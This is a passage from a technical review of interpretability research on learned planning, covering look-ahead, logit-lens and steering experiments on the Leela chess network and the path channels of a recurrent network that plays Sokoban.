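In September 2024 the same commenter published a test of the idea that used Leela's value head. If Leela finds the first move of a mating combination by calculating the mate, the value head should also predict a win, but if Leela finds the move by recognising a pattern, the predicted chance of winning may stay low.

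The test used human-composed problems, which rarely resemble positions from games. Of 193,704 problems from the website of the German problem-chess association Schwalbe, 54,424 followed the normal rules and passed a check by Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. The final set contained the 1,895 problems with only one winning move. White is winning in all of them, and in 1,274 White can force mate in fewer than ten moves.

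Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems, and it solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. It gave White a winning chance of about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed. In solved problems where White was far behind in material, the average predicted chance fell to around zero. The commenter saw no sign of a moment at which the network had found the win, and concluded that deliberate calculation does not contribute substantially to Leela's success in puzzles. The results could not rule out a small or occasional contribution.

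Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. In many of them, Leela may have played the right move because it looked natural, without registering why it wins. The original experiments had guarded against this by using a weaker network to filter the positions. The commenter had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it selected positions that networks play badly.

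The reply explains the low winning chances, but it also concedes that Leela can often find a difficult move without having seen the win. The trend with problem length is less informative. The commenter suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to make the problem beautiful.

In ordinary puzzles the trend is the opposite, with accuracy falling as mates get longer. Lin and colleagues tested their newer Leela network on mates from Lichess. Without external search, it solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. A network that calculates would do worse on longer mates, but so should one that recognises patterns, because long mates are rarer on Lichess and depend on more conditions.

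One position from the same work is harder to reconcile with calculation. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Even a one-move search with a reliable test for checkmate would have found the win on both boards. The network's choice does depend on whether h7 is defended, since copying a feature for "the opponent's rook covers this square" onto h7 lowers the probability of the mating move to 9.3%. In this position, the network seems to weigh such facts against one another, and an irrelevant one can change which move it prefers.

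### A spectrum between patterns and search

Jenner's main reply was that as patterns become more general, there is no point at which recognition stops and look-ahead begins. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for exactly these squares. It could use the same mechanism for the mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally still, it could learn that a pawn which must not open the h-file does not really protect g6, and apply this to captures by any piece.

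Jenner places Leela far from both ends of this spectrum, which runs from a table of stored positions to a tree search without any rules of thumb. He expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He also thinks it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of its strength, though he rejects the claim that the composed problems rule out a larger contribution. His evidence for a more general mechanism is that the same attention heads work across a broad range of positions.

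The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that people can recognise the knight sacrifice at a glance, while calculating an unfamiliar line feels different and takes effort. Calculation can also find very deep combinations that no one has seen before, which widening a pattern step by step might not reach.

Jenner was more cautious about the causal experiments when he spoke to Filan. He said the researchers could think of no explanation for the large effects except that Leela considers future moves in some way, but that it is hard to rule out alternatives. Cruz concedes that the later data cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

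Both sides could accept a narrower claim. In many tactical positions, Leela's choice depends on information specific to a later move, and some of the machinery that handles this information is shared between positions. This meets the definition of look-ahead used here, which does not require a general algorithm. The claim leaves open whether the machinery would work on combinations unlike any in the training data.

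### What playing strength can show

Much of the interest in networks that play without external search came from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations of the legal moves in positions from ten million human games. Their network takes a position and one move as input. To choose a move, a program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value. This takes about 30 forward passes, while Leela's policy network needs one.

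The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and only 1.33% of those puzzles began from a position in the training data, so it can't have relied on memorising individual positions. But a network that had learned many general patterns would also do well on new positions, even without calculating ahead.

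The ratings are less reliable than they look. The same network reached only 2299 against other programs. *CHSM8* (2026) measured the published networks against Stockfish and got 2505 for the largest and 2584 for a network half its size. In *Chessformer*, a newer Leela network reached 2374 with one forward pass per move, on a scale that puts the 270-million-parameter network at 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* does not call any of these networks "grandmaster", because nobody has tested them in games at classical time controls.

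External search still makes these networks much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues rated the policy of an older Leela network at 2292, and the same network with 400 steps of Monte Carlo tree search at 2858. Under the usual rating formula, the version with search would score about 96% against the one without. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network's rating rises from 1658 to 3251 when a program makes 100,000 searches per move. The forward pass is no substitute for a large search, but it might still contain a small one, since a program that already looks a few moves ahead also benefits from looking further.

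More layers might allow a network to look further ahead, and Ruoss and colleagues tested this by comparing networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Accuracy on puzzles was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A commenter on Jenner's post took the levelling-off as a sign that learned look-ahead is shallow. However, the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled any benefit from the extra depth.

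A network can get better at tactics while its playing strength falls. *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, which produced the largest tactical gains in the study but lowered the network's rating by about 260 points. A network's rating is therefore a poor guide to how much it calculates, and puzzle scores do not measure calculation directly either.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

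The commenter on Jenner's post proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but removing one tactical motif from the examples of mates. The network would still learn to play the motif's moves. If it looks ahead, it should follow those moves to the final position and recognise the mate, whereas a pattern recogniser would never have learned to connect this motif with mate.

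Jenner was unsure that the result would be so clear. If the two outputs share most of the network, knowledge of a narrow motif might carry over from one to the other without any look-ahead. Leaving out a broader category, such as all back-rank mates, would be a better test, and removing the motif from both kinds of training would be a stricter one. Nobody appears to have retrained Leela in either way.

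The nearest experiment uses a different network and withholds unusual sets of pieces from training instead of a tactical motif. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's moves after removing every position with, for example, three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. It fully solved 58.8% of puzzles with familiar sets of pieces and 54.7% of puzzles with the withheld sets, so its knowledge does not depend on having seen the exact set of pieces. But an extra queen in a corner may leave a familiar mating pattern intact, so the small drop is compatible with both calculation and pattern recognition.

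Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on unfamiliar starting positions and rules. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but keeps the aim of the game, so it should hurt a player who relies on familiar positions more than one who searches. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. Against opponents on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, perhaps because people rely on familiar positions too. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. That result is difficult to interpret because Black wins by capturing every pawn, and the network had no information about that rule. A network that searched for checkmate would have had the same problem.

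Another proposal is to train Leela briefly on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to mate one of the kings. If Leela has a general procedure for following moves, it should adapt quickly, whereas most patterns for beating an opponent would be useless. Jenner expects Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mainly through something close to pattern recognition. The commenter agreed that the result would be hard to interpret.

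Tests on long forced lines are more likely to produce agreement about whether Leela calculates or recognises patterns. If every move in a line is simple but the combination is new, a stored pattern can't cover the whole line. Solving such a line would be stronger evidence of calculation if patching showed that Leela's choice of the first move depended on the last. Failing to solve it would prove little, because any calculation within Leela's 15 layers must stop somewhere. The puzzles with seven-move lines are the closest existing test, but their evidence is weakest for the moves furthest ahead, which matter most here, and nobody has checked whether the training games contained the same combinations.

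## Does Leela play the move that its look-ahead and its value head favour?

Jenner and colleagues, and later Cruz, studied puzzles that Leela solves, so the move that look-ahead supported was also the move Leela played. The two moves can differ. In a puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. Leela gives this capture a probability of 5.8% and prefers a queen retreat to c8 (37.0%), which leaves Black losing. Yet the move probabilities read out two layers before the end of the same forward pass give the capture 88.3%.

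Sandmann and colleagues call positions "forgotten puzzles" when some middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output ranks another move higher.

### Reading a move from every layer

The 88.3% comes from the logit lens, a method that applies a network's output head to activations from an earlier layer. Leela's policy head normally takes the residual stream after the last of the 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14). Applying it after layer 6, for example, shows the move the network would play if the remaining layers added nothing to the stream.

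Leela needs a modified version because it rescales the stream after every addition, so the later layers would change the numbers even if they contributed nothing. Sandmann and colleagues set those layers' attention and MLP outputs to zero and removed the constants the layers add, but kept the rescaling. Leaving in the constants that belong to the rescaling changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

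The policy head never received middle-layer activations during training, so the logit lens could easily produce nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some language models. One difficulty is that different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, with the final output as its target. It would be unsuitable for studying forgotten puzzles, because the training would penalise the disagreements between middle layers and the final output that define these puzzles.

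In Leela, the untrained lens produces policies that play recognisable chess. Sandmann and colleagues entered each layer's policy in a tournament and set the rating scale using the rating of 2292 that Ruoss and colleagues had reported for a Leela policy network.

| Policy read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
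| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Leela's playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, hardly changes through the middle layers and then rises steeply. The last layer alone adds about 600 points, so it improves Leela's play overall, whatever its effect on forgotten puzzles.

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the first version of the same paper, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) began with the broader question of whether a network refines its answer gradually or does something more complex. Successive layers of a language model tend to converge smoothly on the final prediction, but Leela's layers mostly don't. Until about layer 12, their ranking of the moves has little relation to the final ranking, although the probabilities are already about as concentrated as they will be at the end, so the network is reordering the moves rather than gradually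 concentrating probability on one.

One solved puzzle resembles the knight sacrifice on g6 with the colours reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3, the h-pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h6. In the early layers, the first choice is mostly a capture. The knight move first becomes the first choice at layer 6. At layers 9 and 10 the first choice is a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it is the rook move to h6, one turn too soon. The knight move is the first choice again at layer 13, with 49.2%, and ends at 87.5%.

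### Which puzzles Leela forgets

To collect forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues used filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues, but kept positions where the correct first move was Leela's top choice in a middle layer and no longer its top choice by the end. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which excluded puzzles where the network could not follow up the winning move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves under the same filters.

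Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The right move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, and many are both. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. Of the winning lines, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where a single reliable step of look-ahead should be enough.

The filters favour sacrifices, which partly explains the 87.3%. The same tendency is weaker in a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones contain sacrifices. Forgetting also occurs in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

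### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The correct move can rank first in a middle layer just because it is a capture or a check. Early layers favour captures, some later ones favour checks, and most of these solutions begin with one or the other. In the queen puzzle, the capture on f1 already has a probability of 45.7% after the first layer, which is far too early for the network to have calculated a mate.

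Sandmann and colleagues therefore used the forgotten puzzles to repeat Jenner and colleagues' patching, ablation and probing experiments. The right move still has some probability in these puzzles, so the researchers could measure how much each intervention lowered that move's log odds.

Here too, patching the third move's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, the effect exceeds the 95th percentile of effects from patching a random square. One weight in head L12H12 links the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Zeroing that weight lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, it lowers the log odds more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen puzzle, zeroing the weight cuts the probability of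 the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

In puzzles that Leela fails to solve, the probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Some of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since a probe on a network with random weights is also less accurate on the unsolved ones.

These results show that Leela looks ahead, but the right move might have led in the middle layers even without look-ahead. To test this, the researchers cut the same L12H12 weight and read the policy after layer 13, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move was leading at that layer. The right move lost the lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead cut all the other weights in the head. When they also cut the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%.

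Sandmann and colleagues treat these percentages as lower bounds, because the information may reach the first move's square by other routes. They conclude that Leela computes the correct solution and then does not use it. The evidence is good in the puzzles where removing one or two weights makes the right move lose its lead, but in the others, a general preference for checks and captures might explain the early lead. The tests also cannot show whether calculation or a learned pattern produced the future move.

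In most forgotten puzzles, the right move loses its lead at the last step, the MLP of layer 14. The right move leads in 43.7% of these puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after layer 14's attention step, but by definition it leads in none after the MLP. An MLP moves no information between squares, so this one can't bring in a refutation from elsewhere on the board and can only reweight what the squares already hold.

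### Steering against safe play

The replacement of sacrifices by quiet moves suggests that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed terms from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine whose evaluation programmers had written by hand. Each term c scores one property of a position, such as king safety. A layer's preference for that property is the average change that its policy would bring about:

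Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and the sum is over all legal moves. If a layer gives 60% to a move that raises king safety by 50 points and 40% to a move that lowers it by 25, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 25 = 20.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers shift towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This is only a correlation. The terms used to measure threats and king safety are proxies, since nobody has established how Leela itself represents safety, and they describe the position only one move later.

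As a causal test, the researchers calculated the direction in activation space that most increases each preference in the final output, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added or subtracted that direction on all 64 squares. The best result came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's output, with the change made after layer 13. On general-set puzzles that were not used to choose the strength of the change, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With one fixed setting, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large forgotten set, excluding the few puzzles also in the general set. Random directions helped much less.

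The recovery rate may overstate how many failures come from a preference for safety. The steering also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of its effect may be a broad push towards aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety terms simply mark captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms that separate such moves well do steer somewhat better. But all four safety terms steer better than this relation predicts, although the safety of the player's own king does so only slightly.

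A second check gives more direct evidence of an override. Steering as early as layer 2 works almost as well, yet in the puzzles it recovers, the right move's probability stays close to normal through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds arises in the final layer. Steering therefore seems to weaken the override rather than improve the solution that reaches it. How the final layer implements the override is still unknown, and all the causal tests used a single network.

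### What the training target would have been

Leela's policy was trained to match the results of a search, but that search rarely shares the policy's preference for quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with its original training settings. The right move got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles and, on average, 93.1% of the weight in the resulting training target.

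The final layer increases the network's own training loss on these positions. The cross-entropy between the target and the policy rises from 1.72 after layer 13 to 2.22 after the final layer, whereas on solved puzzles it falls from 1.03 to 0.52. The researchers think that the positions where the loss rises most likely never occurred in training, and that Leela learned a preference for safety that suits ordinary positions and applied it to these exceptions too.

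### The value head one move later

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chooses. These two estimates come from additional runs, in which a program makes each move on the board and runs the network on the new position. The value head produces neither estimate during the pass that picks the move, so the result doesn't show that the network rejects a move it has already rated more highly.

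In the queen puzzle, Leela's value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning from the puzzle position, 0.3% after the queen retreats to c8, and 99.8% after the queen captures on f1. The averages show the same jump.

| Puzzles | Chance of winning in the puzzle position | Chance of winning after the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

In a forgotten puzzle, then, the policy head and the value head tend to both miss the win. The value head's low estimate is usually also an error, because the search used in the training games would almost always have found the winning move.

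The gap between 63.0% and 21.6% is much wider than the one in the test with composed problems, where Leela's estimate was only about ten points higher for the mates it solved than for those it missed. On puzzles from real games, the outputs of the two heads match much more closely on whether there is a win. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as how much material the player has in the two sets.

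The policy and value heads of such a network can disagree even on a single position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero, the system whose training method Leela follows, on a game small enough to check every position. In many cases, the policy head picked the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. This is the reverse of a forgotten puzzle viewed one move later.

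A program can use the value head's more accurate evaluations of the later positions to correct the policy through a one-step external search. It tries every legal move, runs the network on each resulting position and plays the move with the best value. Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela this way as well as with its policy alone. If the program compared only the right move and Leela's choice, it would correct 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. The figure could be somewhat lower if it compared every legal move, because a third move might score higher than the right one.

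Leela's usual tree search takes longer to make the correction, because it first explores the moves that the policy recommends. When limited to 8 positions, it plays the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 92.0% for 128 positions and 99.1% for 2,048. If it uses the policy from layer 13 instead, it reaches 75.3% with 8 positions. The correction also depends on the value head evaluating the later position correctly. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search failed, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost.

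### Room for an internal evaluator

If Leela compared its moves inside one forward pass by the values of the positions they lead to, and its value head reported the outcome, the estimate for a position should be close to that of its best move. In forgotten puzzles, that would be at least 75.6% on average. The actual 21.6% is much closer to a weighted average over all the moves:

V(position) ≈ Σ π(m) × V(position after m)

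The right-hand side comes to 23.0% when calculated from separate runs on the later positions. The right move contributes 12.8 of those 23.0 points, because the policy gives it an average probability of 16.9% and the value head estimates about a 76% chance of winning after it. The value head's estimate for the original position is therefore roughly what we would expect if Leela picked its moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. This doesn't show that the network calculates the sum, since training both heads on the same games could also produce the agreement.

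These results count against one kind of internal evaluator, one that scores the position after each candidate move about as accurately as the value head does and whose scores determine the move. If Leela had such an evaluator, it should rarely retreat its queen when it has a mate in two. The value head is not this evaluator, because the policy head never receives its output.

Leela could still have a different internal score, perhaps one that is less accurate than the value head or that combines winning chances with safety. Leela might also score the sacrifice correctly, say at 0.9 against 0.4 for the quiet move, and then lower the sacrifice's probability in the final layer because it exposes the king. The results on the forgotten puzzles would be the same in each case.

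The steering experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Sandmann and colleagues derived the steering direction from move probabilities, so adding it may make aggressive moves more likely without changing any evaluation of where they lead.

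## What does learned planning look like when it can be read from the weights?

Experiments on Leela show that its choice of move can depend on a later move, but they reveal little about how its weights compute that later move. Researchers have traced much more of the computation in a smaller network that plays Sokoban, and have identified the weights that lengthen a plan by one square.

Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push may make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes in an 8-by-8 area. There is no opponent, so a plan doesn't have to account for an opponent's best reply.

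### A network that repeats its layers

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, which form 32 maps of the board called channels. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. Apart from a pooled summary of the whole board, information mostly spreads from neighbour to neighbour, whereas attention in Leela can connect two distant squares directly.

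The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs them three times before each action. Each run is called a tick. The network keeps its activations from one action to the next, so a plan can continue to develop while the agent walks.

The network learned only from rewards. In the replication that later studies examined, the agent gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. No search program chose its moves, and the network received no model of what its actions would do, so researchers call it "model-free". After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

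Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning only in behaviour. In one test they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, to give the network longer to process the board. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by about 5%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and measured a gain of 4.7% from six such "thinking steps". The success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain shows that the network uses the extra computation, but not that it compares plans.

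### Plans that a probe can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". The correct answers come from what the agent did later in the level.

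Each probe is linear and uses only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. These probes did far better than probes given the input board instead. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores the plan for a square in that square's numbers.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels, a route was direct at first and then changed to a detour because the direct way was blocked. Bush and colleagues see this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and a route can change without the network having scored either version.

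The experimenters tested whether the plan affects the agent's behavior on 200 levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" at the squares of the short route, and the direction that starts the long route at one square. When they edited the agent's own path, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random directions. When they edited the path of a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

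Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on difficult standard levels. Their probe for boxes still predicted at least 90% of pushes correctly 50 steps before they happened. They also made a more careful intervention, which changes the activations h only as much as necessary to bring the probe's reading p·h up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) × p / |p|²

If the reading already exceeds α, nothing changes. Editing a box's direction this way had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. For the agent's direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The network therefore seems to plan mainly how the boxes will move, with the agent's route following from that plan. Once the intervention stopped, the network usually replaced a poor plan with a better one.

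### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles gave the network time to develop its plan before a push it could not undo.

Most of the 13,702 cycles collected begin in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the plan read by the probe has an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 51%, versus 68% at the same point in other levels. The score rises by 0.96 points per step during cycles, versus 0.60 at comparable steps outside them.

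Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removes about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, and these networks partly replaced the cycles with waiting.

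Without the extra time, the network tends to push the first box too early. In one level, it pushes a box where it blocks another from its target, but after six thinking steps it pushes the boxes in an order that works. A few circles are probably accidents, but the experiments make it likely that training rewarded most of them because they give the network more time to compute.

### Path channels

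The probes show that the network contains a plan, but not how it builds one. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and the kernels that connect them. Many channels stand for a single direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box will move right from that square.

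The researchers use the term "path channels" for the channels that hold the plan. To check their labels, they changed the activations and measured how often the agent switched to an action the researchers had chosen.

| Channels | Number | Success of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of boxes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Movement of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Paths in several directions | 29 | not reported |
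| Next action, on the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, copied across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes and agent | 8 | not reported |
| No clear meaning | 21 | not reported |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. The high scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because these are the last stage before the output. The score for box movement is more informative, because those channels also represent pushes many steps away. The score for agent movement is lower partly because it includes moments when the agent was pushing a box, when these channels matter less.

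When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a single map per direction would not be enough, so the network has short-term and long-term channels. While the short-term channel for the first box's move is active, it keeps the second box's move in a long-term channel. Once the first box has crossed, the second move passes into a short-term channel.

To find out where the plan persists over time, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of one group of channels at a time. At every step, they replaced the group's activations with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from an empty state. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels could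 explain at most part of the difference.

### How a path grows

Suppose a box stands on square a1 and has to reach a target on c4. The route runs right along row a to a4 and then down column 4, with a wall to the right of a4. Each square on the route needs an arrow showing which way the box will leave it.

| Round | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | ↓ |
| After one extension | → | → | | ↓ | ↓ |
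| After two extensions | → | → | → | ↓ | ↓ |

The kernels that read the input board draw the first arrows, one for pushing the box off a1 and one for pushing a box from b4 onto the target. The network then extends the path from both ends. Pushing the box right from a1 moves it to a2, so the arrow on a1 adds to the "right" channel on a2. A box can reach b4 from above, so the arrow on b4 adds to the "down" channel on a4. After another round, the arrow on a3 leads to a4, which already has an arrow, so the path is complete.

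Leaving out the gates and most of the channels, the update for the "right" channel on a square s looks roughly like this:

new right(s) = right(s) + a·right(left neighbour) + b·right(right neighbour) + t·down(upper neighbour) − w·down(s) − stop(s)

The term with a extends a path forward, and the term with b extends it backward. The term with t lets the path turn, as a box that arrives from above may continue to the right. In the real network, the weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it. The last two terms make the directions on a square compete, and they stop the path at walls and targets.

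These weights contain part of the rules of Sokoban. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the kernel moves the activation by the same distance. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the kernels a transition model, the part of a planning program that computes the result of an action. The model is incomplete because the network handles each box separately and does not construct the whole board after the push.

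The explanation also predicts a failure and how to repair it. Activations weaken as they spread, and in a level of 40 by 40 squares the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares, so the original network fails. When Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the kernels, the plan reached further and the network solved the level. The main text of their 2026 revision gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solves zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 for the unmodified network. On large boards, a small probe selects the action because the network's own output layers fit only the standard size.

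Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Most also showed the competition between directions.

### Dead ends and rival paths

In the small example, the backward chain could also continue upward from a4, away from the box. A method that extends paths in every plausible direction needs a way to remove the useless pieces.

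Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network removed one dead-end path in a 20-by-20 level. The chain from the target reaches a fork, where it can go straight up or turn. Going straight produces the stronger activation, so the chain continues up, turns at a wall and then runs into another wall. The activation on that last square becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels spread negative values as they do positive ones, so the negative value travels back along the path to the fork, weakening the path. The other branch then becomes active and leads to the box.

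The researchers tested this by making the negative values at the wall positive. The bad branch then persisted, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the intervention on cases, taken from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the short-term channels also using negative values for other purposes, including the competition between paths.

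This competition is easiest to see when two paths are equally good. In a level built to have two such paths, a box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appear in the activations within the first few ticks. On the box's square, "down" and "right" start with similar strengths, but each reduces the other. As an invented example, suppose "down" starts at 0.62 and "right" at 0.60, and each new strength is 1.5 times its own old value minus 0.5 times the other's. The gap doubles every round, and after five rounds the strengths are 0.93 and 0.29.

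In the real network, "down" wins because its connection to itself is slightly stronger. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both paths remained active. The network therefore represents two candidate futures at once, and a known set of weights determines which one prevails. The experiments on Leela have not produced a comparable account of how its lines compete.

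### Where is the evaluation?

A path's strength is like a score in some ways. The network keeps the stronger of two paths, and a path weakens if it leads into a wall. The intervention at the wall is especially relevant because changing the sign of a few activations at the far end of a branch changes which branch survives at the fork.

But path strength does not measure how much reward a plan will bring. It leaves out the penalty of 0.1 points per step, which adds up to a full point over a ten-step detour. The network still tends to choose short paths, because a short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the others.

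Taufeeque and colleagues separated the effects of speed and path length using a level with a short and a long path. They started the network with both paths built to within two squares of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which reached the target with the higher activation. An evaluator that counted steps would have chosen the shorter path. In ordinary levels, competition between paths gives nearly the same result as counting steps, although nothing in that competition measures length.

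Another difficulty is that the same number represents both the plan and its strength. A strong "right" activation means that the box will go right, so adding to it could push the choice in that direction, much like raising the probability of an action. The pruning experiment is better evidence for a score because the change begins far away and reaches the fork through the network's own kernels. It suggests that path strength tracks whether a route is open and connected. This is a narrow kind of evaluation, but it is useful in a game where the reward for solving the level offsets the penalty for 100 steps.

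It also applies to one box at a time, while a plan's success depends on all four. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels may contain rules that prevent such mistakes, since they seem to matter more on difficult levels. The researchers cannot explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the agent slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

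The network's value output predicts the reward to come, including step penalties. During training, this prediction serves as a baseline, and an action becomes more likely if its result exceeds the prediction. The value and the policy are separate outputs of the same final layers, and the value does not affect the choice of action when the network plays.

The 2024 study looked for this value inside the network. A probe given the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the value output, and one given only averages over the board did almost as well. Probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers found no sign that these detected values for different plans. They think the value output mostly reflects the number of squares the agent still has to cross. If so, it summarizes the plan the network already has and is computed too late to help choose between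 plans.

The same research group has changed how it describes these findings. In 2024, they defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because they had found neither simultaneous plans nor values for them. The first version of Taufeeque and colleagues' later paper had "a transition model and value function" in its title and described the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that has learned to search. In the revision, they compare path strength to a Q function, which gives the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state, but note that path strength does not account for the length of the path.

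The first version already included the caveat about length, so the two versions differ more in terminology than in evidence. A real Q function would include the step penalty. The experiments do support describing the network as generating rival paths and selecting among them by a strength that depends on what lies ahead. Whether this counts as a value function depends on how much of the reward a score has to capture.

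### A transformer that works back from the goal

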